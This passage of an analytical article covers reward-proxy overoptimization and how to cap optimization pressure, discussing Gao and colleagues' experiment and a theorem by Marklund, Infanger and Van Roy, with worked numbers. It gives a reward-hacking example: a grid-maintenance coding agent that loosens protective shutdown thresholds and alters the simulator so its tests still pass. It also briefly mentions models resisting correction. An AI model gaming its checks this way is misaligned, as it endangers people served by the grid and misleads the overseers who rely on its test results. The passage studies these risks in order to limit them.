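A developer who is willing to estimate the danger can subtract the expected loss from the expected gain. If each unit of pressure adds a 1 percent chance of a permanent loss of 50, whichever value of c is true, the expected gain falls by 0.5·d and the best pressure halves for every c. The maximin choice falls from 2 to 1, the even-odds Bayesian choice from 3.33 to 1.67, and the minimax regret choice from 4.47 to 2.24. The cap then depends on the 1 percent figure, which the developer can't measure safely.

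Restricting the model's capacity limits optimization less directly. Using a smaller language model barely moved the peak in Gao and colleagues' experiment, so it would not have prevented overoptimization there. A smaller model might still be less able to resist correction.

### Simple proxies and highly capable optimizers

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study an agent that knows how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. The proxy depends only on outcomes, and the designer sets it before the agent learns about the environment.

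Marklund and colleagues call an agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two levels. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network sets the higher level. It would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function sets the lower level, because it might rearrange the whole world to get a high score.

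Their theorem says how much information about the true reward a proxy needs to keep performance above the threshold. Let v be the threshold and u a measure of how well the agent does with a random reward (the average plus half a standard deviation). Let p be the highest chance, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. The proxy must then contain at least

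(1/p) · [v·log₂(v/u) + (1 − v)·log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))]

bits of information about the true reward.

The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. If only one outcome in a million is attainable in a given environment, the proxy has to rank a good outcome first in each of about a million different sets. The term in brackets grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer.

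With v = 0.5, u = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A human choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is a lot but not impossible.

Marklund and colleagues give a much higher figure for a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of such outcomes. If the proxy rewards fewer outages and passing simulation tests, the agent might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and change the simulator so that the tests still pass.

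This figure seems too high. The formula depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are, which can be very different from how long a full description is. Even if u were 1 in 10^100, the term in brackets would be only 165 bits. Terabytes would be needed only if nearly every detail of the outcome had to be right.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad tells the agent nothing about another. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes that have the same reward. The factor 1/p then depends on how often the agent can reach some outcome in a group. They argue that it could still be in the millions, but that requires every outcome in a group to be possible only in the same few environments. A group such as "the power stays on" is probably attainable in most environments, which would make 1/p small. A small lower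 bound doesn't show that a proxy is safe, but it removes this reason to expect a catastrophe.

In practice, developers also revise their proxies, which the theorem doesn't cover. Marklund and colleagues suggest continued learning from human feedback as one way to reduce the risk. They leave open whether their result applies to a model trained with early stopping and then deployed without further training.

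### What the theorem implies for a cap

Marklund and colleagues also proved that, however little information the designer can provide, optimizing some proxy with positive but limited pressure does better than the best policy chosen without information. They control the pressure with a KL penalty. They assume that the numbers of policies and outcomes are finite, and that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out to be better than others.

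The result makes sense because, at very low pressure, the gain is roughly the pressure times the covariance between proxy and true value among the starting policies. This covariance can be positive even if the proxy is only slightly informative. In the running example, likewise, every pressure below 1/c is an improvement.

But the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and pressure exist. It doesn't establish that the developer's own proxy is suitable or how low the pressure must be, and the improvement could be tiny. That improvement is also measured against an uninformed policy, whereas a developer usually starts from a trained model that is already useful.

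To choose a cap, the developer therefore still has to decide which errors to take seriously. In the running example, each cap protects against every c up to a certain size:

| Pressure | Largest c that does no harm | Gain if c = 0.05 | Gain if c = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3.2 | 0 |

A developer who suspects that c could be four times the severe value would have to stop at a pressure of 1 to be sure of doing no harm. Stopping there instead of at the maximin pressure of 2 yields 0.25 less if the error is severe and 0.85 less if it is mild, but it avoids a loss of 2 if c is 1.
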